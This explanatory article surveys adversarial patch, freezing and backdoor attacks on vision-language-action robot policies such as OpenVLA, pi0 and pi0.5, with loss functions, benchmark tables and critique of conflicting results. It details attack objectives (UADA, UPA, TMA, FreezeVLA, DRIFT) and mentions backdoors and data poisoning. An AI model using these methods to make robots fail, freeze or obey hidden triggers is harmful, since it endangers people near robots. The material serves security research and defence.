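# Adversarial attacks and backdoors in vision-language-action robot policies

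## What is a vision-language-action model, and where can an attacker reach it?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. Given a picture of a kitchen counter and the words "put eggplant into pot", it outputs a small movement of a robot arm, then another for each new picture until the task ends. Researchers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of human-controlled robots. Google's RT-2 established the approach in 2023 by treating robot actions as extra words in a language model's vocabulary. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, developers are now working on VLAs for driving, surgical assistance, factories and homes.

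Security research on these models deals mainly with two threats. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a trained model's input that an attacker optimises to cause errors without modifying the model. The standard example is a printed sticker in the camera's view. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular mug, is present. Following a single step of control is the easiest way to see where each threat can be introduced.

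### One control step

In *OpenVLA*, Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) trained an open model of the same name, with 7 billion parameters, on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. At each step, the model receives the instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. It does not receive the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives no earlier images; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which builds on OpenVLA, gives the model's history length as one.

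Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, process the image in parallel. SigLIP's features capture meaning, such as that an object is a pot, while DINOv2's capture finer spatial detail, such as where the pot's rim is. Each encoder divides the image into patches and returns 256 vectors, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes. The model joins the two sets of vectors patch by patch, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the converted image vectors and the words of the instruction together as one sequence.

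What comes out is a command of seven numbers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write it as

[ΔPx, ΔPy, ΔPz, ΔRx, ΔRy, ΔRz, gripper]

that is, three shifts of the robot's hand, three rotations, and the state of the gripper. The first six are changes relative to the hand's present pose. The gripper value is absolute, from 0 for open to 1 for closed, and a separate inverse-kinematics program works out how the arm's joints must turn to produce the movement, according to documentation from the Jetson AI Lab, NVIDIA's tutorial site for robot computing. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again, about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

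This feedback can correct an error as well as enlarge it. If one bad command puts the hand slightly off course, the next image shows the hand's new position, and the model may steer back. But a patch lying on the table stays in view, so it affects every later step. The way most VLAs are trained also makes recovery harder. They learn by imitation, which means training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrator's action as probable as possible given the image and the instruction. A model trained only on skilled demonstrations sees few examples of recovering from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators seldom make them. Wang and colleagues observed that an error in one of the seven numbers tends to spread and grow over a rollout (one complete attempt at a task). The number of pixels an attacker changes is therefore a poor guide to how far the arm ends up from where it should be.

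### Tokens and chunks

OpenVLA produces its seven numbers as discrete tokens. For each dimension, Kim and colleagues took the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the actions in the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins. Excluding the extremes keeps a few outliers from making the bins too wide. Llama 2's vocabulary had only 100 spare slots, so they replaced its 256 least-used tokens with bin numbers. The model is then trained to predict the next token, just as it would be for text. Each movement thus becomes seven classification problems. Attacks on classifiers have been studied for a long time, but they do not carry over unchanged. Wang and colleagues point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the output by one bin fools the classifier but barely changes the arm's movement. To have a meaningful physical effect, an attack has to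 shift the output by many bins or shift it in the same direction repeatedly.

The other main design outputs continuous numbers, and many actions at once. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model processes the images and text, and a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", uses flow matching to refine random noise in ten steps into a sequence of 50 future actions, called an action chunk. Slower arms carry out 16 of these actions, over 0.8 seconds, before the model takes in another image, and faster arms carry out 25, over half a second. Li and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot", during which one corrupted image determines everything the arm does. *π0.5* (Black, Brown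 and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that uses both designs. It first learns from discrete action tokens, which makes training faster, and gains a flow-matching action expert in a second stage, because generating tokens one at a time is slow on a moving robot.

Developers can change how a model outputs actions by replacing only the last stage of the network. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, for instance, replaced OpenVLA's token output with a layer that emits continuous values. Models have also become smaller, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most of the underlying vision-language models at 2 to 4 billion parameters. Not every model still has a separate vision encoder. NEO-VLA, which researchers from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia released in November 2026, feeds pixels into the main network through one light layer and keeps flow matching for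 the actions, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). This design moves the entry point for adversarial images but does not remove it.

### Control without separate modules

A policy is the function that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes. In a VLA, one network learns the whole policy end to end. The older arrangement is a pipeline in which a perception program turns the image into a list of objects and positions, a planner turns the list and the goal into a path, and a controller follows the path. An engineer can read what each stage passes to the next, and a second program can check it, for example by testing whether there is really a cup at the listed coordinates or whether the path passes through a person standing at the table.

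In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a general chain that runs from task and observation through world state, internal reasoning and plan to action, which changes the world and produces the next observation. They note that an end-to-end VLA may expose none of the three middle steps. When a language model writes a plan for a conventional controller to execute, the plan provides a checkpoint before the robot moves. An end-to-end VLA has no such checkpoint, so the first visible sign of a corrupted input is the robot's movement.

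Pipelines and VLAs differ less sharply than their labels suggest. Perception modules in a pipeline are often neural networks too, with the same weaknesses, and a checkpoint gives no protection if the controller accepts every plan by default. Some VLAs also produce an intermediate step. π0.5 first writes a subtask in plain text, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates its actions from the images, the joint state and that subtask, without using the original command again. A monitor could read the subtask but could not tell from it whether the motion that follows is the right one. That motion goes almost directly to the hardware. Black and colleagues state that simple controllers track the model's target poses at 50 Hz, with no additional trajectory planning or collision detection.

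### The attacker

Three questions describe an attacker well enough to compare one experiment with another: when they have access, what they know, and what they want.

An attacker can reach a model as early as data collection. Kim and colleagues drew OpenVLA's demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 robot datasets and more than 2 million trajectories from many laboratories. Anyone who contributes recordings to such a pool has some influence on the models trained on it. An attacker can also intervene during training, by fine-tuning a model or distributing the finished weights. Fine-tuning now takes little compute. Using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, Kim and colleagues adapted OpenVLA to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor while training 1.4% of the parameters. Li and colleagues describe a resulting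 threat in which an attacker submits a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning service and never needs to handle the full model. Openness helps only partly, because OpenVLA's own robot data are public but the makers of SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 published weights without the training data.

Finally, at deployment, an attacker can change the scene in front of the camera, the wording of the instruction, or the sensor readings from the robot's joints. An adversarial perturbation needs access only at this stage. An attacker must plant a backdoor earlier, and it then needs a trigger in the scene, which may appear by accident. Liu, Guo and colleagues classify attacks by the first boundary the attacker crosses, so they count a backdoor with a visual trigger as a supply-chain attack, even though the trigger reaches the model through the camera.

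Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its weights and compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. A black-box attacker can at most query the model or put things in front of the robot. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Anyone who downloads OpenVLA has white-box access to it, and Li and colleagues found that most published VLA attacks and defences use it as their main target. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the easiest conditions for an attacker, on a 2024 model that outputs tokens. To attack a company's private model, an attacker must hope that an attack made on one model also works on another, which is called transfer.

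An untargeted attack succeeds if the robot fails in any way, for example if its arm misses, freezes or wanders off. A targeted attack must produce a specific behaviour that the attacker chose, so it is harder to achieve and often more worrying.

We can define the two threats formally using f(o, ℓ; θ), the action that a policy with weights θ returns for observation o and instruction ℓ.

- Adversarial perturbation: with θ fixed, find a change δ from an allowed set Δ that maximises the error of f(o + δ, ℓ; θ), or brings the output closest to a chosen action.
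- Backdoor: produce weights θ′ such that f(o, ℓ; θ′) ≈ f(o, ℓ; θ) on ordinary inputs while f(T(o, ℓ); θ′) ≈ a\*, where T adds the trigger and a\* is the attacker's action.

The attacker searches over inputs in the first line and over weights in the second, usually by corrupting the data or training procedure that produces the weights. The choice of Δ affects what access the attacker needs. It may allow a faint change to every pixel, which requires access to the camera feed, or any colours within a small square, which someone could print.

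Researchers have studied some of these possibilities more than others. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected for their survey up to August 2026, 29 involve perception and sensors, and only 4 involve the robot's structured picture of the world or of its own body. They warn that such counts measure what researchers have studied, not what attackers are likely to do.

### LIBERO and the measures

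Many of the results come from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created it to study how robots retain old skills while learning new ones, not to test security. It has 130 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, each with 50 demonstrations by a human operator. VLA researchers have since settled on four suites of ten tasks each. Kim and colleagues measured the success rates below after fine-tuning OpenVLA separately on each suite, running 1,500 trials per suite with no attacker present.

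| Suite | What varies between tasks | OpenVLA's clean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout of the same objects | 84.7% |
| Object | The object to pick up | 88.4% |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | 79.2% |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | Objects, layouts and goals, over longer tasks | 53.7% |

Newer models do much better: DoNews gives NEO-VLA's average on LIBERO as 95.3%.

The simulator marks each trial as a success or failure by testing logical conditions on the final arrangement, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. An arm that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to placing the bowl can still pass, and an arm that freezes gets the same zero as one that swings at full speed. This simplification is reasonable for measuring skill, but it leaves out most of the information about harm that a security evaluation would need.

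The success rate is the share of trials that meet the conditions, and the failure rate, which Wang and colleagues use as their task-level measure, is the remainder. The attack success rate (ASR) should be the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their aim, but papers compute it in at least two ways. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 trials on clean input and 40 of 100 under attack. One definition is 1 minus the success rate under attack, which gives 60% but includes 20 failures that would have happened anyway. The other is the share of clean successes that the attack turned into failures, (80 − 40) / 80, which gives 50%.

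The gap between the two definitions becomes large on hard tasks. A blank sticker that had no effect on OpenVLA would have an ASR of 46.3% on LIBERO-Long under the first definition and zero under the second. In general, if S is the clean success rate and A is the success rate under attack, the two ASRs differ by A(1 − S)/S. This difference is zero when the attack reduces success to zero, and small when the model almost never fails on clean input. A reported ASR of 100% therefore means the same thing under both definitions, but an ASR of 60% is hard to interpret without the clean success rate.

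Neither formula suits a targeted attack, because an arm that merely drops the bowl has failed at its task without doing what the attacker chose. The measure must instead count the trials in which the robot did what the attacker chose. For a backdoor, researchers also report the task success rate without the trigger, since a backdoor that ruined ordinary performance would soon be noticed.

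## How can a small patch in the camera's view make a robot fail?

An adversarial patch is a small image that an attacker optimises to disrupt the model whenever the patch is in the camera's view. The attacker inserts the patch into recorded robot images, runs the model, measures how wrong the resulting actions are, and uses the model's gradients to adjust the patch's colours to make the actions worse. Because the attacker repeats these steps across many recordings, one finished patch can work on scenes and tasks not in the recordings.

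Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, ran one of the earliest tests on VLAs, entirely in simulation. Their white-box patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 40.8% to 100% over six tasks, and that of LLaRA, another open VLA, from 14.0% to 94.5% over fourteen. Heavily blurring the whole image also produced high failure rates (87.5% and 60.8%), so these models handled degraded images badly in general. The team made the patches with the standard method for attacking neural networks, which uses a loss measured against a chosen output. That loss did not account for how far, or in which direction, the arm would move.

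### From wrong bins to wrong movements

Wang and colleagues included the arm's movement in the attack's objective. An attack can make the model choose the wrong bin every time without disturbing the task, because a shift to a neighbouring bin barely moves the arm (on a range from −1 to 1, each of OpenVLA's 256 bins is a little under 0.008 wide), and the model may correct the remaining error when it receives the next image.

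The baseline, called the Untargeted Manipulation Attack (UMA), is the ordinary attack on classifiers. It lowers the probability of the correct bin but, unlike the paper's own three objectives, doesn't restrict which bin replaces it.

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes each action towards whichever end of its range lies farther from the correct value. The attacker minimises

L_UADA = E[ Σᵢ (y_soft,i − y_adv,i)² ]

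where E is the average over the recorded images, i runs over the attacked dimensions, and y_adv,i is the farther bound. The term y_soft,i is the average of all 256 bin values, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each bin. The attacker needs this average because the winning bin changes only in jumps, and between jumps there is no slope to follow. Suppose the model puts 60% of its probability on 0.2 and 40% on −1. The robot still executes 0.2, but the weighted average has already fallen to −0.28, so the optimisation registers progress and continues in the same direction.

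The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) treats the three position values as a single arrow in space. With a for the correct movement and a′ for the movement under attack, the attacker minimises

L_UPA = E[ α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖ ]

The cosine is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so lowering it turns the hand off its path. The second term shrinks as the arrows move apart. Wang and colleagues tried four weightings, which gave average failure rates between 86.5% and 93.4%. They chose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, which puts most of the weight on direction.

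The Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA) makes the model output a value the attacker chooses. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary training, with the attacker's value in place of the demonstrator's. In the main experiments that value was 0, which for a position or rotation means roughly no movement along that axis.

### How far the arm strays

A failure rate gives no indication of how wrong the individual movements were. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Normalized Action Discrepancy (NAD):

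NAD = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢ / d_max,i

Here n is the number of attacked dimensions, dᵢ is the distance between the attacked action and the correct one, and d_max,i is the largest distance from the correct action that the range allows. For example, if a single attacked dimension has bounds −1 and 1 and a correct action of 0.2, the farther bound is −1, at a distance of 1.2. If the patch changes the action to −0.4, the distance from the correct action is 0.6, and NAD is 0.6/1.2 = 50%. An error of one bin would give an NAD of about 0.65%.

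Dividing by the largest possible error puts dimensions with different ranges on one scale. But NAD ignores direction, so an error towards a person's hand counts the same as an equal error away from it, and errors that cancel from one step to the next count the same as errors that add up.

### Results in simulation

Wang and colleagues attacked the four versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on the four LIBERO suites, and ran each suite's 10 tasks 50 times. The patch covered 5% of the camera image, about 50 by 50 pixels. They chose its position for each suite so that it hid neither the robot nor any object, which means a blocked view of either could not explain a failure. As a control, they put a patch of random noise in the same place.

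They made one set of patches using simulated recordings and the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, and a second set using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a dataset of 60,096 trajectories from real robots. They then tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator. They had therefore never used the gradients of most of the models they attacked, although all of these models derive from the same OpenVLA weights.

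The table gives average failure rates over the four suites for attacks on the three position dimensions together.

| Patch | NAD, simulated recordings | Failure rate, simulated recordings | NAD, real-world recordings | Failure rate, real-world recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% | – | 28.3% |
| UMA (baseline) | 11.4% | 99.5% | 23.8% | 78.8% |
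| UADA | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| UPA | 14.5% | 89.7% | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| TMA, towards 0 | – | 100% | – | 86.6% |

The attack's effect comes mostly from the pattern on the patch, since a random patch accounts for little of it. Most of the random patch's effect was on one suite, Spatial, where the failure rate rose from 15.3% to 28.8%. On Goal, it changed almost nothing.

UMA, the plain attack on classifiers, made the robot fail in 99.5% of trials, which seems to conflict with the argument that misclassifying bins hardly affects movement. The likely explanation is that UMA shifts the action well past the neighbouring bin. In the worked example above, its NAD of 11.4% would be an error of about 0.14, or between 15 and 20 bins, and an error of that size at every step is enough to miss a bowl. The specialised objectives add little to the failure rate in this setting, but they do produce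 larger errors. Wang and colleagues saw small deviations in the arm's path under UMA and much larger ones under UADA. Under UPA the motion became chaotic, and the hand sometimes left the camera's view. With patches made from real-world recordings, UADA also had a higher failure rate than UMA, 100% against 78.8%.

However, a larger NAD does not guarantee more failures. In both settings, UPA had a higher NAD than UMA but a lower failure rate. Whether a task fails depends on which errors persist and whether the task can tolerate them, and NAD doesn't measure either because it is an average over separate images.

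Wang and colleagues showed this dependence on the task by using TMA to attack the seven dimensions one at a time. With patches made from simulated recordings, holding any single position value at 0 caused failure in more than 99% of trials. Holding the rotation about the x-axis at 0 caused failure in only 67.6%, because picking up a bowl does not require that rotation.

They also tried forcing the first dimension to 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1. With the simulated recordings, the model's output differed from the chosen value by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, or about 6 to 17 bins, and between 74.2% and 87.8% of trials failed. The patch controls this one number fairly closely, but it is still far from controlling the robot because it targets the same value at every step. It can hold the hand back or make it drift to one side, but it cannot take the arm through a sequence of movements, such as picking up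 a knife in place of a spoon. The failure rates for TMA count any trial in which the original task failed, whatever the arm did instead.

Two other groups have since run these attacks on OpenVLA, and the results from simulated recordings mostly hold up. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports failure rates of 100% on all four suites with a UADA patch and 90% to 99% with a UPA patch. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates of 92.2% to 100% with UADA, but an average of only about 49% with UPA.

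Results conflict for patches made from real-world recordings. Wang and colleagues reported that UADA patches made from BridgeData V2 caused failure in 100% of trials. When Fu and colleagues made UADA patches from the same dataset and source model, the four OpenVLA models failed in about 36% of trials, against 32% with random noise. Fu and colleagues optimised for 500 iterations where Wang and colleagues used 2,000, which may explain part of the gap. Fu and colleagues were also using UADA as the baseline for their own attack, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline well. The 100% figure for patches made from simulated recordings has independent support, but so far only one group has reported that figure for patches made from real-world recordings.

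### On a real arm

Wang and colleagues also tested a UADA patch on a real robot arm, a Universal Robots UR10e that OpenVLA controlled through one fixed webcam. They ran 100 trials. The main text describes three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating objects), while the supplement lists four instructions: put a carrot on a plate, put corn on a plate, put the carrot in a bowl, and set an overturned pot upright. The attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials.

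That figure covers only tasks the model could perform without the patch, so it is closer to the second definition of attack success rate given earlier, the share of clean successes turned into failures. It may still include some ordinary failures, since a policy that can do a task sometimes fails at it. Wang and colleagues give no result for a random patch on the real arm, so it is unknown how much of the 43% comes from the optimised pattern.

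Even taken at face value, the result is less than half the effect seen in simulation. A printed patch looks different as the lighting and viewing angle change, whereas a patch pasted into the image always has the same pixels in the same place. Wang and colleagues randomly rotated and sheared the patch during optimisation to prepare for this, but that evidently solved only part of the problem. How much the attack weakens outside simulation may also depend on the set-up. When Wang, Xu and Li used a UPA patch against OpenVLA on a different arm, a WidowX AI, success at placing a toy duck in a bowl fell from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20. In the UR10e trials, successful attacks made the arm move erratically, as in simulation, which is more serious for anyone standing next to the robot than its failure to pick up the carrots.

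### Why do some patches look like robot joints?

Some of the finished patches resemble the joints of a robot arm, although no term in the objectives rewards this. Wang and colleagues suggested that VLAs often learn from a single robot seen from a few camera positions, so the model's choice of action comes to depend on the robot's appearance. An optimiser searching for pixels that strongly influence the action would then find pixels that look like the robot.

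They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. The LIBERO versions of OpenVLA fit the description well because they were fine-tuned on one simulated arm. The original OpenVLA, which they used to make their real-world patches, fits less well because its training recordings came from several laboratories and more than one kind of robot. A direct test would be to train the same architecture once on a single robot and viewpoint and once on many, then compare the patches that work against each version.

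Fu and colleagues interpret the same resemblance differently. They argue that a VLA must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. OpenVLA can locate the arm only from the image, because it receives no joint positions. In their view, the model may mistake a patch that looks like an arm for its own, plan the movement from the wrong position, and end up in the wrong place. Their maps show the vision encoder's attention split between the real arm and a UADA patch.

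A simple control pasted in an ordinary picture of a robot arm, with no optimisation. The four OpenVLA models failed in about 50% of trials, compared with 32% for random noise. The effect was large on Spatial (66.2% against 26.8%) and slight on Goal (28.8% against 24.6%). Looking like a robot therefore accounts for some of the failures, but a UADA patch made from simulated recordings causes many more.

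Wang, Xu and Li recorded the features that the vision encoder typically produces where the robot is visible, then searched attacked images for the same features. A UADA patch produced strongly robot-like features at its own location and left most of the image unchanged. When they inserted a natural-looking second arm into the scene, OpenVLA's success rate dropped from 53–78%, depending on the suite, to 1–7%.

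They then optimised UADA patches under a penalty for altering the features of the real arm. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it did no more harm than a random patch. This is the closest anyone has come to a causal test, and it suggests that the attack depends on disrupting how the model represents the robot. The result is not conclusive, because any strong extra constraint can weaken an attack. The penalty also covered the features at the arm's true position but did not prevent the patch from resembling an arm.

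This evidence supports the idea that robot-like patterns mislead OpenVLA about its own body, but it only shows how the patches affect a trained model. The original hypothesis, that OpenVLA became vulnerable because its training showed it too few robots and viewpoints, remains untested.

### Images that make the robot stop

A robot can also fail by doing nothing. A TMA patch that holds all three position values at 0 comes close to this, since the hand can still turn and grip but can hardly travel. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack meant solely to cause inaction. The attack changes every pixel faintly, by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, rather than adding a visible patch like the attacks above, so the attacker has to alter the camera feed itself. The attacker knows the model's weights but not the instruction the user will give.

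Many VLAs have an output that halts movement. For OpenVLA it is a "do nothing" token. For SpatialVLA, a model with added information about 3D positions, it is the marker that ends an action sequence. The attack raises the probability of that output. The difficulty is that an image which freezes the robot under "pick up the carrot" may have no effect under "open the drawer". The attack deals with this by solving two problems in alternation:

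min over x′, max over p₁ … p₂₀:  Σⱼ L(F(x′, pⱼ), freeze),  with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 4/255

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, F the model, and L a loss that is small when the model outputs the freezing token. The attacker starts with 20 instructions, either sampled from other data or written by OpenAI's o3 model, which is shown the image. The inner step rewords each instruction to make freezing less likely. It finds the word with the most influence on freezing, replaces it with a synonym, and keeps the synonym if freezing does not become more likely. The outer step then adjusts the image to make freezing more likely under all 20 instructions at once.

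The synonyms soon stop making sense. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". This doesn't weaken the attack, because the sentences only need to provide varied wordings for the image to overcome.

The success rate is the share of altered images that put the model into a consistent frozen state when it receives the task's original instruction. The averages over the four LIBERO suites show which components matter.

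| Attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Image optimised for one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| Image optimised for 20 sampled instructions | 92.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, with the synonym search | 93.2% | 65.1% |
| Synonym search on 20 instructions written by o3 | 95.4% | 73.3% |

For OpenVLA, nearly all of the gain comes from using 20 instructions instead of one, and the search for difficult synonyms adds only about one percentage point. The search matters more for SpatialVLA, where it adds 16 points when the instructions are sampled and about 3 when o3 writes them. The full method averages 76.2%, including 59.8% on π0. The attack also depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. On SpatialVLA, it was almost useless with a limit of one brightness level and exceeded 95% with a limit of eight.

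Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a perturbation that freezes the arm keeps working because the camera's view stays the same, whereas one that makes the arm swing changes the view and soon stops fitting the image. This is plausible where nothing else in the scene moves. The experiments used only simulation benchmarks, so they do not show how long a freeze would last with people walking past or the daylight changing.

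The harm from a freeze depends on the job. For an arm sorting groceries, a freeze does no more than an emergency stop would, but in surgery or in traffic, a sudden stop can injure someone. A frozen robot is also easy to mistake for one that has finished its task or is on standby, so an operator may take longer to step in than with an arm visibly out of control.

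## Are models that generate continuous actions harder to attack?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted OpenVLA, which outputs discrete tokens. π0 and π0.5 instead generate continuous actions by flow matching, and early results suggested that this makes them harder to attack. For instance, the freezing attack worked much less often on π0 than on OpenVLA.

### A benchmark of ordinary disturbances

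*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and a third model on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance. The paper was presented at ICLR 2026 as *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*. Five of the disturbances corrupt the commands after the model has produced them, for example with random noise or a constant offset. Six corrupt the camera image, three change the surroundings (a push on the arm, three irrelevant objects, shifting light), and three reword the instruction. The table averages success rates within each group.

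| What the disturbance affects | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the arm | 44.5% | 17.7% |
| Camera image | 62.6% | 29.7% |
| Surroundings | 74.8% | 50.6% |
| Instruction | 80.9% | 55.4% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 34.4% |

The gaps between π0 and OpenVLA were widest under two image disturbances, at about 51 points each. With the image rotated, π0 had a success rate of 73.3% and OpenVLA 22.3%. With heavy random noise, the rates were 51.4% and 0.8%. Dead pixels were an exception and reduced both models to about 21%.

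Some of the difference existed before any disturbance. π0 completes 96.0% of tasks on clean input, whereas the four clean rates that Kim and colleagues measured for OpenVLA average 76.5%. Under disturbance, π0 succeeded at about 65% of its clean rate and OpenVLA at about 45%, which is still a clear advantage for π0.

It is less clear that flow matching explains π0's advantage over OpenVLA. The two models also differ in their underlying vision-language model, training data and inputs, which for π0 include a second camera and the joint angles. The third model, π0-FAST, is a closer comparison because it shares π0's vision-language model but outputs tokens. It scored only 5.1 points below π0, although the gap widened as the noise grew stronger. Guo and colleagues attribute this difference to the way π0 generates actions. Even if they are right, that accounts for less than a fifth of the 28-point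 gap between π0 and OpenVLA.

None of the 17 disturbances came from an optimiser. Even the category called "adversarial prompts" consists of typing errors, hesitations and irrelevant clauses. Random noise tests a model on typical bad images, while an attacker searches for the rare pattern that does the most damage, so a model that handles noise well can still do badly under attack.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, used an optimised patch and also found OpenVLA the least robust of the models they tested. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) pushes the vision encoder's output away from its values for clean images and changes how closely that output matches the instruction. But EDPA's objective does not use the actions or the process that generates them, so a model could withstand the attack and still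 have a weakness in its action generator.

### How flow matching produces an action

Let A be a chunk of future actions and o the observation, which here includes the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. In training, developers take a demonstrated chunk A, draw random noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,  0 ≤ τ ≤ 1

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated chunk. Between them it moves in a straight line at the constant velocity A − ε. The network v_θ learns to predict that velocity from the mixture and the observation by minimising

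L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

A working robot has no demonstrated chunk to aim for. The model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocity in K = 10 equal steps, called Euler updates:

A^(τ+Δτ) = A^τ + Δτ · v_θ(A^τ, o),  Δτ = 1/K = 0.1

For example, one number in the chunk might start as noise at −0.5 when the correct action is 0.5. The correct velocity is then 1, and ten steps of 0.1 carry the number from −0.5 to 0.5. If a patch makes the first predicted velocity 0, the number is still at −0.5 after one step instead of −0.4. If the other nine velocities stayed at 1, the final action would be 0.4, a modest error. But each later prediction depends on where the previous step ended, and the equations allow the network either to steer back towards 0.5 or to make further errors because of the first.

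Researchers disagree about how repeated refinement affects a disturbance. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* that refinement smooths the disturbance away before it reaches the arm. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), who used the early steps to plant a backdoor during training, argue in *FlowHijack* that refinement amplifies an early error.

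*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) tested this on π0. The model received a patched image during one of the ten steps and clean images during the rest, while the experimenters tracked how far the velocity strayed from normal. After an early injection, the deviation first shrank, consistent with the smoothing argument, but then grew about threefold even though every later step used a clean image. This shows that an early error can persist through later steps. The experiment measured velocities, not task failures, so it doesn't show how often such an error alone would make a task fail.

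### Aiming at the first step

DRIFT, which Tae and Lee published in August 2026, is a patch attack on the predicted velocity. The patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera, and lies over the gripper. With o⁺ for the observation that contains the patch δ, the attacker maximises

L₀(δ) = E ‖v_θ(ε, o⁺) − v_θ(ε, o)‖²

This is the squared difference between the first velocity the model predicts with the patch and the first it predicts without the patch, starting from the same noise. The objective covers only the first step, but when the robot runs, the patch stays in the image for all ten updates and can disturb every one of them.

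To find the vulnerable steps, Tae and Lee optimised a separate patch against each one, numbered 0 to 9. A patch aimed at any single step from 0 to 5 made almost every task fail, while one aimed at steps 6 to 9 made almost none fail. Step 0 was no more effective than the next five, but they preferred it because an error there has the most steps left in which to grow, and because it needs only a single pass through the velocity network, whereas reaching step 5 means running the five steps before it.

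Attacking several early steps together was unexpectedly less effective than attacking the first step alone. The attack success rate averaged 99.8% for the first step, 77.5% for the first three and 79.7% for the first five. Success also varied widely in the multi-step attacks, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points on the Goal suite when the patch targeted three steps.

Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The gradient for each step gives the change to the patch's pixels that would most increase the velocity error at that step. The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine of about −0.35, so a change that increases the error at one tends to reduce it at the other, and the gradients partly cancel when an attacker adds them. For example, the sum of two equally long gradients at that angle is only 57% as long as their combined lengths. Tae and Lee measured the same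 ratio on real gradients, and it fell from 1.00 for one step to 0.94 for three, 0.88 for five and 0.45 for all ten.

In a supplementary test they applied PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning that removes from each gradient the part that opposes another.

| Steps attacked | ASR, plain sum | ASR with PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

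Attacks on three and five steps recover once PCGrad removes the conflict, which is good evidence that conflict causes much of the loss. It probably isn't the only cause, because three steps lose just 6% of their gradient length to cancellation, yet the main experiment shows a drop of 22 points. Attacking all ten steps also remains weak after the correction. The table also weakens the claim that one step is best, since with PCGrad a patch aimed at three or five steps works just as well. The remaining advantage of attacking a single step is that it takes less computation.

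### Results on π0 and π0.5

Tae and Lee optimised each patch on images from the Spatial suite only, then used it unchanged on all four suites. They compared DRIFT with a random patch, EDPA, and UADA, which pushes OpenVLA's actions towards the ends of their range. Their ASR is the share of clean successes that the attack turned into failures. NAD is the average error as a share of the largest possible error, measured here against the model's own clean action.

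| Patch | π0: ASR | π0: NAD | π0.5: ASR | π0.5: NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

The patches on π0 were 32 pixels on each side, except EDPA's, which had no effect at that size and needed 64. All the patches on π0.5 were 64 pixels on each side and covered about 8% of the wrist image. The newer model therefore required a patch with four times the area.

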